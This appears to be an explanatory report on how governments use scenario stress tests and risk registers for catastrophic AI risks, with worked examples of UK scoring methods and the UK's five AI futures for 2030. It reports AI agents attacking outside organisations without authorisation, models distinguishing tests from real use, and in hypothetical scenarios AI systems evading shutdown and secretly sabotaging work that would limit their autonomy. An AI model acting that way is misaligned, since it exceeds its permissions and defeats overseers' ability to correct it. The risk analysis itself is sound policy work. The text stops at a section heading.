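# Scenario stress tests for catastrophic AI risks in government threat assessment

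## What a scenario stress test is and which AI catastrophes it is used for

In a scenario stress test, government officials describe in detail a severe event that has not yet happened, from its first signs to its consequences, and then assess whether a particular plan, capability or institution would still work. Governments use the method for risks that are too rare or new for anyone to estimate their likelihood well. Catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are now a leading example.

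A ministry that pays pensions might have a cyber incident plan written for a criminal group breaking into the ministry's own network. The officials who wrote it expected to notice within days, call in their contracted security firm, and get help from the national cyber agency. But the intruder could instead be an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. A company might build the agent to do software work, and the agent might break into other organisations' systems in pursuit of its task. It could spread through several hundred of them, including the supplier that runs the ministry's payment software.

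Parts of the plan immediately look weak. The security firm has dozens of other clients calling in the same week, and the cyber agency has to choose whom to help first. The ministry may not learn that it is affected until the AI company tells it, and the plan names no contact at the company. It also gives nobody the authority to cut off the payment supplier two days before pensions are due. The ministry can fix these weaknesses without knowing how likely the event is.

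The case is invented, though recent events come close to parts of it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. After an accidental breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began a review and was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to find the full extent of the activity. Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, reported that Australia's prime minister had rebuked OpenAI for its slow response. The invented case is larger in scale, spreads from one victim to the next, and includes the loss of a supplier the ministry cannot do without.

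Some specialists doubt that such an event needs special treatment. David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of agentic security, argues in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that the response still comes down to basic security practices, whoever the target is. A stress test can help a ministry decide whether it needs a separate plan. If its ordinary cyber plan works in the agent scenario, the ministry has less reason to write another.

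### The basic terms

A scenario is a coherent description of how an event or a future could unfold, made without claiming that it will. It becomes part of a stress test only when someone uses it to check whether a specific plan, capability or institution would still work under those conditions.

A reverse stress test starts from a failure, such as two weeks in which the ministry pays no pensions, and works back to the conditions that would cause it. For example, the payment supplier might have to go down while the backup depends on the same cloud company and the security firm has no staff free. Officials then ask what could cause all of these conditions at once. The approach suits AI because nobody has to guess in advance which kind of AI failure will occur.

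Both kinds of test feed into threat assessment, a government's judgement of who or what could harm the country, by what means and how badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, uses a formula familiar from national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability is the weakness those actors can exploit, and consequence is the harm that follows. In a stress test, officials take the threat as given and examine vulnerability and consequence.

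Suppose nobody knows whether the yearly chance of the agent failure is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Any estimate of the risk is then uncertain by a factor of 100. But if the ministry halves the harm by setting up a second way of paying pensions, it halves the risk at both ends of the range. The ministry still needs some view of likelihood to decide whether the second route is worth the cost, because halving a tiny risk may not be. Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they vary independently, and with AI they may not. The Federation of American Scientists points out that weak oversight of a powerful AI system could end in a loss of control, at which point the system itself becomes the threat.

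A forecast, by contrast, estimates how likely an event is. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in its assessment of the period to 2027 that the spread of AI-enabled tools will "highly likely" give more state and non-state actors the means to break into networks. An NCSC assessment from January 2024 explains that its analysts tie such phrases to set ranges of probability, with "highly likely" meaning roughly 80 to 90%. Over many such judgements, the accuracy of these probabilities can be checked against what happened. A country can forecast an attack accurately and still have no working plan for it, so a stress test examines whether the government would cope, without estimating how likely the attack is.

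Stress tests matter most under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the likelihoods or even the list of possible outcomes. Incident reports and tests of new models do narrow the range of what could happen with AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which gives no likelihoods, therefore goes too far in claiming that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". But the evidence may arrive after the decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Testing a plan is one of the few useful things a government can do in the meantime.

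### Three things that governments call scenarios

A risk register is a government's list of risks, scored for likelihood and impact. An entry is commonly based on a single bad case, which UK officials call the reasonable worst-case scenario. They write it so that they have something definite to score. For the agent failure, the scenario might be a page long and give the number of organisations hit, the days of disruption and the cost.

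People who do futures work use "scenario" much more broadly, to mean a picture of the world some years ahead. They produce these pictures in sets and make them differ on purpose. The Government Office for Science has published five for AI in 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has four, which Bengio and colleagues describe as ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. Nothing in particular has to go wrong in these futures. Officials use them to ask whether a policy, such as handing benefit claims to AI systems, would make sense both if progress stalled and if it sped up. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held jointly with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

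In a tabletop exercise, the scenario is a script of events that the organisers reveal on schedule while officials play their own roles. For example, a payment supplier might stop answering its phones, a journalist might call an hour later about a leaked memo, and by the afternoon an AI company might admit that it does not know how many copies of its agent are running.

Using the word "scenario" for different things causes practical problems. A worst case written for scoring has too little detail for an exercise, and a description of 2030 contains no event for a duty officer to respond to. Someone who has seen a likelihood score beside a scenario in the register may also mistake descriptions of possible futures for forecasts. The Government Office for Science partly addresses this by asking policy teams to write narrower stress-test narratives from its broad ones.

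The different uses have different origins. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, borrowed the word "scenario" from film and theatre. He wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and run, a subject with no history to draw on. In the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil embargo, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, gave its managers several contrasting futures, some of which included a sharp break in oil supply. Bank supervisors added the hard pass mark. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve described a hypothetical deep recession and calculated whether each of the 19 largest American bank groups would have enough capital to get through it. Britain's financial regulator began to require reverse stress tests soon afterwards.

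### What counts as a catastrophic AI risk

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the things listed in the act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026),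 a law firm's briefing, describes the definitions in Illinois and New York as virtually identical. Illinois has put its emergency management and homeland security agency in charge of its law.

A threshold like this helps a company determine when its legal duties apply. It is less useful for deciding how severe a stress test should be, since one bad storm can do a billion dollars of damage without overwhelming a national government. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, instead defines a catastrophe by the state's ability to respond. It is an event that requires the highest level of state response and whose effects the authorities cannot at first manage. An existential risk would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The CNAS definition fits stress testing better, because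 the only way to know whether the authorities could manage an event is to examine their means of responding to it.

AI-enabled cyberattack has the most evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, covers a later advisory from CISA, the US cyber defence agency. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A catastrophic attack would stop hospitals, power or payments in many places at once.

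The evidence for biological attack is more indirect. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it is still hard to tell how much material barriers hold novices back. Planners therefore have good reason to take the scenario seriously but very little evidence for judging its probability.

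Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025. In August 2026 the news site CyberScoop reported on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, which the company called the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization". The behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. The incident shows that agents can attack an outside organisation when no human has told them to. It falls well short of a lasting loss of control, because OpenAI was able to investigate and change its systems afterwards.

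Systems that depend on AI can fail without an attacker and without the AI escaping human control. CNAS's examples are a financial meltdown set off by AI trading and an accidental exchange of weapons through AI-enabled command systems. A bank or hospital that has handed its work to AI agents may also no longer have the staff to take the work back. A malfunction of this sort could kill more than 50 people and still fall outside California's definition, because the model would have done none of the things the definition lists. A government that copied its scenarios from the statute would therefore leave out this kind of failure.

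### Why these risks are hard to assess

Analysts can count past floods and house fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened at full scale, and the harm from one can't be estimated simply by scaling up small incidents. Responders can help most of the victims when a hundred organisations need it, but if ten thousand need help in the same week, most will have to wait, and the damage per victim will rise along with the number of victims.

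Capabilities also change faster than governments write assessments. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which found that in March 2024 leading models could finish about half of software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026, they could finish about half of those that take 12 hours, so the task length had doubled roughly every three months. If that pace held, an assessment one year old would describe systems that could manage tasks only a fifteenth as long. The measure covers only software tasks, at a modest success rate, so it does not translate directly into danger. But cyber tests show similar jumps. The UK's AI Security Institute runs models against simulated networks. No model had got through one particular network until a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had already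 published results for an earlier version. Bengio and colleagues note that tests can also miss dangerous capabilities because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Unlike floods, criminal groups and hostile states look for ways around defences. Bengio and colleagues describe a small-scale example, in which users refused by an AI system sometimes still get harmful output by rewording the request or splitting it into steps. A count of past attacks therefore reflects the defences of the time, and the likelihood of the next one depends partly on what the government does about it. Stress tests are limited in the same way, because a plan that copes with one scripted attack may fail against an opponent who changes tactics halfway through. A government that publishes the weak points it has found also shows that opponent where to attack.

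## How a likelihood-based risk register works and where it stops being enough

Most governments have a risk register long before they stress-test an AI scenario, and they use it to decide which dangers need a plan. In the UK, departments and local emergency planners work from the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and the public gets a shorter version. The latest public edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, according to a companion document, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

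The register already contains scenarios, usually one per risk, but officials write them to score the risk, not to check a particular plan.

### How an entry gets its score

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates emergency planning, begins by asking experts in government, universities and industry what could go badly wrong. According to its *Risk assessment methodology*, the aim is a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many events share.

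An older internal method paper, released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, shows how officials decided what to leave out. An accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials could rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable. They set a risk aside for later review if a more likely one had similar effects, and could also set one aside if they had too little evidence to assess it. This keeps guesswork off the register, but a new technology can create serious risks well before anyone has much evidence about them.

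Each risk on the list goes to a lead government department, normally the one that handles the subject day to day. The energy department, for example, leads on a national power outage. The lead department assesses the risk and must make sure response and recovery plans exist, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on emergencies that would affect the whole country at once, according to the UK Government's (2025) update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

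The department then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after discounting highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. According to the older method paper, scenarios should be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports or past events. Having every department write a worst case prevents comparisons between the best case of one risk and the worst case of another. Departments can add scenarios where the effects or the planning would differ a lot, so coastal, river and surface water flooding each have their own.

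The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a register of health risks that follows a similar method, gives more detail on how scenarios are written. Analysts list the forces that drive a risk, such as public behaviour or medical technology, then assume that each develops over the next five years in a way that makes the outcome severe.

The next step is to estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks because threats from people change faster. Departments estimate the chance of a flood or an accident from data, models and expert judgement. For attacks, officials weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the three into one percentage, according to the UK Government's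 *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

Officials score impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. They combine the scores into one. The guide to the 2026 edition uses the same likelihood bands and impact labels as the 2025 edition, which is the source of the figures for deaths and cost below.

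| Score | Chance within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Likelihood and impact get separate scores, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The top likelihood band starts as low as 25% because everything on the register is fairly unlikely.

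Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the entry, looking for weak evidence and for scores that are out of line with those of other risks. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which they draw as lines extending from the dot that marks the risk. Some of these lines are very long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 entry for a digital outage ranges from 1% to over 25% in likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic in impact.

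The combined risk matrix omits the lines and shows each risk as a number in a box. The scales are logarithmic. An event that scores 3 for likelihood is about five times as likely as one that scores 2, and each step up in impact multiplies the deaths by about five and the cost by ten.

A risk's position on the matrix affects how officials plan for it. Under the older method, risks in the red part were likely to need their own plan, while general arrangements covered limited and moderate risks. Officials had to use their judgement for severe but unlikely risks, which would include most AI catastrophes.

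Officials also draw planning assumptions from the scenarios, such as the number of casualties that hospitals must be able to treat. In 2026 the government assessed 23 response capabilities against these assumptions and, for the first time, set up a dedicated team to challenge the findings. So the UK already does a form of stress testing after compiling the register. But because the assumptions come from the register's own scenarios, the assessment will not show that the country is unready for a type of failure that has no entry or whose one scenario was badly chosen.

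Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes a different way of scoring risks. Participants include federal, provincial and municipal officials, Indigenous organisations, academics, companies and volunteers. They discuss a scenario and vote on the size of each kind of impact to the nearest order of magnitude. Hazard experts rate the likelihood from historical data, and the group refines the ratings in discussion. Canada also separately assesses whether it has the capabilities to prevent or limit the harm, and considers how each risk might change over 30 years. The capability assessment makes the Canadian method closer to a stress test than the UK matrix is. But it is as hard in Canada as in Britain to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by starting from historical data.

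### How much one box can hide

Suppose a department judges that a cyberattack has a 3% chance of causing a £2 billion loss. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.03 × £2 billion = £60 million

The estimate could be wrong without changing the overall assessment much. The expected loss would be £20 million at the bottom of the band (1%) and £100 million at the top (5%).

Now take an AI catastrophe that would cost £200 billion and has a likelihood in the lowest band. The band has a ceiling of 0.2% but no floor. An event that only just met the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year would have a chance of about 0.002% over two years. The expected loss therefore lies somewhere between these two figures:

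0.00002 × £200 billion = £4 million

0.002 × £200 billion = £400 million

The AI catastrophe might matter anywhere from a fifteenth as much as the cyberattack to nearly seven times as much without changing its place on the matrix, so a minister with money for only one of the two could not use the matrix to choose.

The top impact score has no ceiling either, so a £20 billion loss and a £2 trillion loss both score 5. At a probability of 0.2%, the expected loss is £40 million for the first and £4 billion for the second. The threshold for the top score is higher in the health register, at more than 5,000 deaths, but that score also has no upper limit.

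Ministers may reasonably want to spend more on preventing a very large loss than its expected value suggests. A state can recover from many separate £2 billion losses, but a single loss of £200 billion could strain its finances for a generation. This makes it more important to understand the risks with the lowest likelihood and highest impact, where the matrix's scores are least informative.

### Why analysts distrust risk matrices

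Risk analysts have criticized risk matrices for years. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox found that a matrix could lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events tend to be rarer, as they usually are on a national register.

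The UK scales can rank a risk above one with a much larger expected loss. A 4.9% chance of losing £9 billion has an expected loss of £441 million and scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for economic cost. A 5.1% chance of losing £1.1 billion scores 4 for both and so ranks higher, although its expected loss is only £56 million, about an eighth as much.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including such reversals and the neglect of uncertainty, and argues that organisations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Others prefer to repair them. In 2015 Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish safety researcher, suggested plotting risks on continuous scales instead of sorting them into boxes. That would correct the example above, because the £9 billion and £1.1 billion losses would no longer share a row. It would not help with the £200 billion catastrophe,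 because nobody knows where to place it on the likelihood scale. A quantitative model would face the same shortage of evidence, but it could at least carry the whole range through to the result, so that a minister would see "£4 million to £400 million" instead of a single box.

The UK register also distorts comparisons by assessing the likelihood of attacks over two years and accidents over five. An attack and an accident that each have a 4% chance over their assessment periods both score 3, even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year. If its yearly chance stayed the same, the attack would have nearly a 10% chance over five years, which scores 4.

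The public edition can also mislead readers because officials protect sensitive information by merging some attacks into groups and plotting the average. The 2025 matrix rates cyberattacks on infrastructure as moderate in impact. Yet The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in its coverage of the 2023 edition that the worst case for an attack on the electricity network was a total failure of the national system. The register rates that failure as catastrophic when an accident causes it. A hospital manager who planned from the public matrix alone could easily underestimate such an attack.

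### Scoring attackers as if they were weather

In an earlier version of the register, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published, British officials plotted accidents and attacks on separate matrices and warned that the scales were "not directly comparable". An attack could be rated "high" for plausibility without being more likely than not. Planners nevertheless gave the top right corner of both matrices the same priority. Today accidents and attacks share one matrix, which makes it much easier to compare a flood with an attack, but the underlying estimates still differ greatly in quality. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review commissioned by the Cabinet Office, found that confidence is higher for risks with a long and reliable record, and limited for attacks because the threats change so quickly.

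Because attackers adapt to defences, defending against one risk in the register can change the likelihood of another. If one bank strengthens its security, for example, a criminal group may target a different bank instead. Acting on the register can therefore make some of its scores wrong, even if they were right when officials set them.

Intelligence analysts' vocabulary is also too coarse for the lower end of the scale. On the standard UK yardstick, "remote chance" means 0 to 5%, which covers the register's three lowest likelihood bands. Analysts who think an attack has a remote chance must find a more exact number before officials can plot the attack, and for a new kind of attack they may have little to base that number on.

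An AI agent that breaks into other organisations while doing an ordinary task fits neither procedure. Officials can't weigh an attacker's intent if no human meant the agent to attack anyone, and they have no long history of similar accidents to count. They would also have to choose between the two-year and five-year periods, and that choice alone can move the score by a band.

### Scoring risks one at a time

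According to the older method paper, the NSRA scores only single events, not combinations of them. Officials record two kinds of connection beside each entry. Linked risks share a cause or cause one another, as when a severe storm makes river flooding more likely. Compound risks have separate causes but make each other worse, as when heavy snow falls during a fuel shortage. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, that policymakers are encouraged to identify both kinds at every update. The health register does score one combined scenario, in which several winter illnesses occur at the same time.

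Noting that two risks are connected is easier than working out how much the connection matters. Suppose the payment supplier in the pensions example and the cloud company that hosts its backup each have a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if the same AI agents can reach both companies, the cloud company might fail in half of the cases where the supplier does. The chance that both fail is then 2.5%, ten times higher. Each company's entry on the register would have the same score in both cases.

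Using one scenario for each risk can also hide the total size of the risk. Suppose AI agents could stop pension payments in ten distinct ways, each with a 0.15% chance. Each one alone belongs in the lowest band, but together they have a chance of about 1.5%, which is two bands higher. *Building resilience* warns of this effect and adds that different versions of a risk may need different responses. The inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic later pressed the same point about plans built around influenza. The government is now reviewing the NSRA method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for a risk, and intends to make changes from 2027.

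The register also has difficulty with slow changes. When an MP asked how it took account of climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied that it focuses on discrete events over the next two to five years. Long-running pressures, including AI as a general risk, go into the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a separate assessment of 26 risks. Splitting the two makes each document easier to use, but a chronic risk can lead to an acute one. For example, a benefits office's growing dependence on AI agents would be a chronic risk, and a sudden failure that stopped all payments would be an acute one. The 2026 guide does require departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, worsen the acute events they are responsible for.

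### The case for keeping the register

A government without a register would have worse faults than these. Without a common scale, money would tend to go to whichever department told the most alarming story or had the most recent disaster. A shared scale also makes it easier to see when a judgement changes. In 2026 officials raised the impact rating for a failure of the drinking water supply to catastrophic, after new analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. Water companies and local planners can see the new score and dispute it.

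A register also gives ministers a basis for budgets. If two floods would do the same damage and one is a hundred times more likely than the other, the government should usually spend more on the likely one. Even a rough likelihood is enough for that. The critics at the Royal Academy of Engineering want governments to base decisions mainly on impact and preparedness, but they still see likelihood as useful for frequent events with good historical data. They also consider it relevant where a government cannot quickly expand its response. For example, a government cannot train specialist cyber responders during the week of an attack, so it has to decide years ahead how many to employ.

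The academy's alternative is a matrix that plots impact against preparedness. Officials would write a range of scenarios for each risk, estimate the harm, and assess how well existing plans and capabilities would deal with it. The academy tried the approach on flooding with staff from the environment department and the Environment Agency, and in 2025 the government began work with it on a pilot. The matrix is appealing for AI risks because officials can fill it in without estimating probabilities, and a risk's position changes as plans improve. But if officials used it alone, they would direct money towards severe, neglected risks even when those risks were very unlikely. The academy calls for safeguards so that likely risks do not lose funding because the plans for them are already good.

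Accountability is the other strong argument for a register. Each entry belongs to a department, so Parliament and auditors know whom to question. How much this achieves depends on whether anyone follows up. Severe space weather has been on the public register since at least 2017. Yet the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government had an incomplete understanding of how different sectors planned to respond, and that officials had done only limited testing of those plans in exercises. The entry gave the auditors something to check, but listing the risk for nearly a decade had not been enough to get the plans properly tested.

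### When to add a stress test and when to drop the score

In the summer of 2026, two British bodies disagreed on whether to score a hypothetical threat. The 2026 guide gives "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, a 5–25% chance over five years and a catastrophic impact. A month earlier, the UK Health Security Agency had left disease X out because it considered its very similar method inappropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expected that a new disease would probably resemble one of its existing scenarios.

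The national register's use of likelihoods is easier to defend for pandemics, which have a historical record. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and a coronavirus caused another in 2020. Five in a little over a century implies a chance of roughly 20% in any five years. The chance of a catastrophic pandemic is lower, because not all five were catastrophic. Officials can still choose a likelihood band without knowing which pathogen will come next, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

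The decision should therefore depend on the range of likelihoods that well-informed experts would defend. If that range fits within one or two neighbouring bands, the score is worth keeping. Officials should add a stress test if the impact score is 4 or 5 and the response relies on people or supplies that they could not obtain during the emergency. They should also add one if the risk could take several forms that need different responses. Disease X meets these conditions, so it should have both a score and a test.

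A stress test should replace the likelihood score when the likelihood range covers three or more bands, its two ends would lead to different decisions, and no evidence that could settle the matter will arrive before the decision is due. The entry should stay on the register, with its department, its impact score and the full range of likelihoods. But officials should stop using a single likelihood score to rank it, and should base their preparations on what fails in the test.

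The likelihood estimate for the digital outage spans at least three bands, from 1% to over 25%. Even a 1% chance of losing communications and emergency services justifies a plan, so officials can keep the score and add a stress test. For the agent failure at the pensions ministry, the test should replace the score, because the yearly chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 and the right decision changes across that range. At 1 in 10, the five-year chance is about 41%, a score of 5, and the ministry should pay for a second payment route at once. At 1 in 1,000, the five-year chance is about 0.5%, a score of 2, and the ministry might reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

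Ministers deciding what to spend can then ask experts whether the catastrophe's probability is above a threshold, which is less demanding than asking them to estimate the probability itself. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would halve the loss from the £200 billion catastrophe. It would save £100 billion if the event happened, so on expected loss alone it is worth buying if the probability is above 0.01%. Experts who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above 0.01%.

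## Choosing a set of scenarios

The pensions ministry in the earlier examples already knew which event it wanted to prepare for. Most departments start with a vaguer worry about AI and have to choose among thousands of ways the technology could develop or fail. A stress test can reveal only the weaknesses that would matter in its scenarios, so a bad plan can look sound if the scenarios are poorly chosen.

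### What to settle first

Officials should start with the plan they want to test, because it determines what period the scenarios should cover. A cyber incident plan needs scenarios that could begin tomorrow and run for days or weeks. A ministry deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for AI agents that handle benefit claims needs scenarios that describe the world several years ahead, including some in which the supplier has gone bankrupt or tripled its prices.

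The audience affects how many scenarios to use and how detailed to make them. Duty officers need an event they can respond to hour by hour, while ministers choosing between budgets need a few contrasting futures they can keep in their heads. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, a study of Norwegian defence planning, cites a rule of thumb that decision makers can work with at most four scenarios.

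Severity is the hardest of these choices. The most useful scenarios are severe enough that officials do not know whether the plan would work. The ministry would learn little from testing an afternoon's failure at the payment supplier, which its plan would almost certainly handle, or a year-long closure of every bank in the country, which no pensions plan could handle.

Norwegian planners treat coverage and severity separately. They first define broad classes of scenario, such as a limited attack, to work out which tasks the armed forces must be able to perform. Then they write specific cases within each class, with a scale and a timetable, to work out how many people and how much equipment those tasks need. A government could choose AI scenarios the same way.

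### The UK's five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science wrote its June 2026 scenarios for specialist and non-specialist policymakers in every department of the British government, so it kept them broad. They run to 2030, with a short outlook to 2040, and focus on effects on the UK. The office wanted them to be "stretching" but "balanced" between risks and opportunities.

It built them from six critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is highly uncertain:

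- **Capability:** how good AI becomes, and at what.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their models.
- **Security:** whether AI systems stay under control, and how much harm malicious users do with them.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them.
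- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on rules for AI or race each other.

Each uncertainty has an axis from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the lowest and highest plausible outcomes for 2030. Even a 1 for capability therefore means AI well ahead of mid-2026 systems, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. The five futures score as follows, although an annex instead gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

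| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI little autonomy, and defences contain most of the harm. AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

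In both middle futures, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of the work, allied countries agree on safety standards, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and British unemployment reaches recession levels as firms replace staff.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost everything from 2029. The leading system developed hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. The United States and China don't take the warnings seriously because they are racing each other.

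Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but very different levels of danger, so a department should be wary of selecting scenarios by capability alone. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given and kept only the last three scenarios. That suited its main question of how the health system should deploy AI and get value from it. But to test whether hospitals could withstand a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, the department would need to bring back Open Frontier, where such attacks frequently disrupt critical infrastructure.

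The Government Office for Science declined to estimate how likely each future is. *Three Big Ideas #63*, a newsletter from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, supports using the set without such estimates and warns readers against concentrating on the future they think most likely. This is sensible advice for a workshop, because people who know which future is judged most likely may stop thinking about the others. But nobody can exclude likelihood from the process entirely, and officials had already used it to decide which combinations were plausible enough to consider.

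### How 32 combinations became five

The office made that selection with the help of general morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes the basic steps. A group breaks a problem into its most important variables, lists the possible states of each, and works out which states can occur together.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the original exercise, which took place in 2023. Desk research and expert workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which officials grouped into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each of the five two extremes, such as open or controlled access. They knew this was unrealistic, but it limited the number of combinations to 32.

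Officials then compared each end of each axis with both ends of every other axis. They could remove any combination containing two outcomes that could not plausibly occur together. This left 13 combinations. Experts voted on these to help find five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". As the office developed the full narratives, it replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5. More than 70 experts contributed to the project. The methodology chapter does not list the 19 rejected combinations, so readers cannot judge from it whether any deserved a test.

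Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives formulas for the amount of work involved. If there are n axes with v points on each:

Combinations = vⁿ

Pairwise checks = n(n − 1)/2 × v²

For the 2023 exercise, this gives 32 combinations and 40 pairwise checks. Reading all 32 combinations would have taken officials less effort than checking the pairs. The checks were still useful because officials had to find a specific reason for each rejection.

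In 2026 the office separated labour displacement from adoption, which raised the number of axes to six. Using only the two ends of each axis:

Combinations = 2⁶ = 64

Pairwise checks = 15 × 2² = 60

But the 2026 axes have five points each:

Combinations = 5⁶ = 15,625

Pairwise checks = 15 × 5² = 375

At a minute each, a group would need about 260 hours to read all the combinations but only about six hours to check the pairs. A computer could then delete every combination containing a forbidden pair. Ritchey reports that the technique can remove 90% or even 99% of combinations, which would still leave between 156 and 1,562 futures. Models of the distant future often keep a larger share because no one can confidently rule out much. Officials would therefore need either a very strict filter or software that sorts the remaining combinations into groups.

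The Government Office for Science does not report a new shortlist or vote for 2026. It rewrote all the scenarios with new evidence, but four of the five are recognisably based on the 2023 set. This kept the set familiar to departments that had used the earlier one, but the choices made in 2023 still influenced which futures officials considered three years later.

### What a consistency check can throw away

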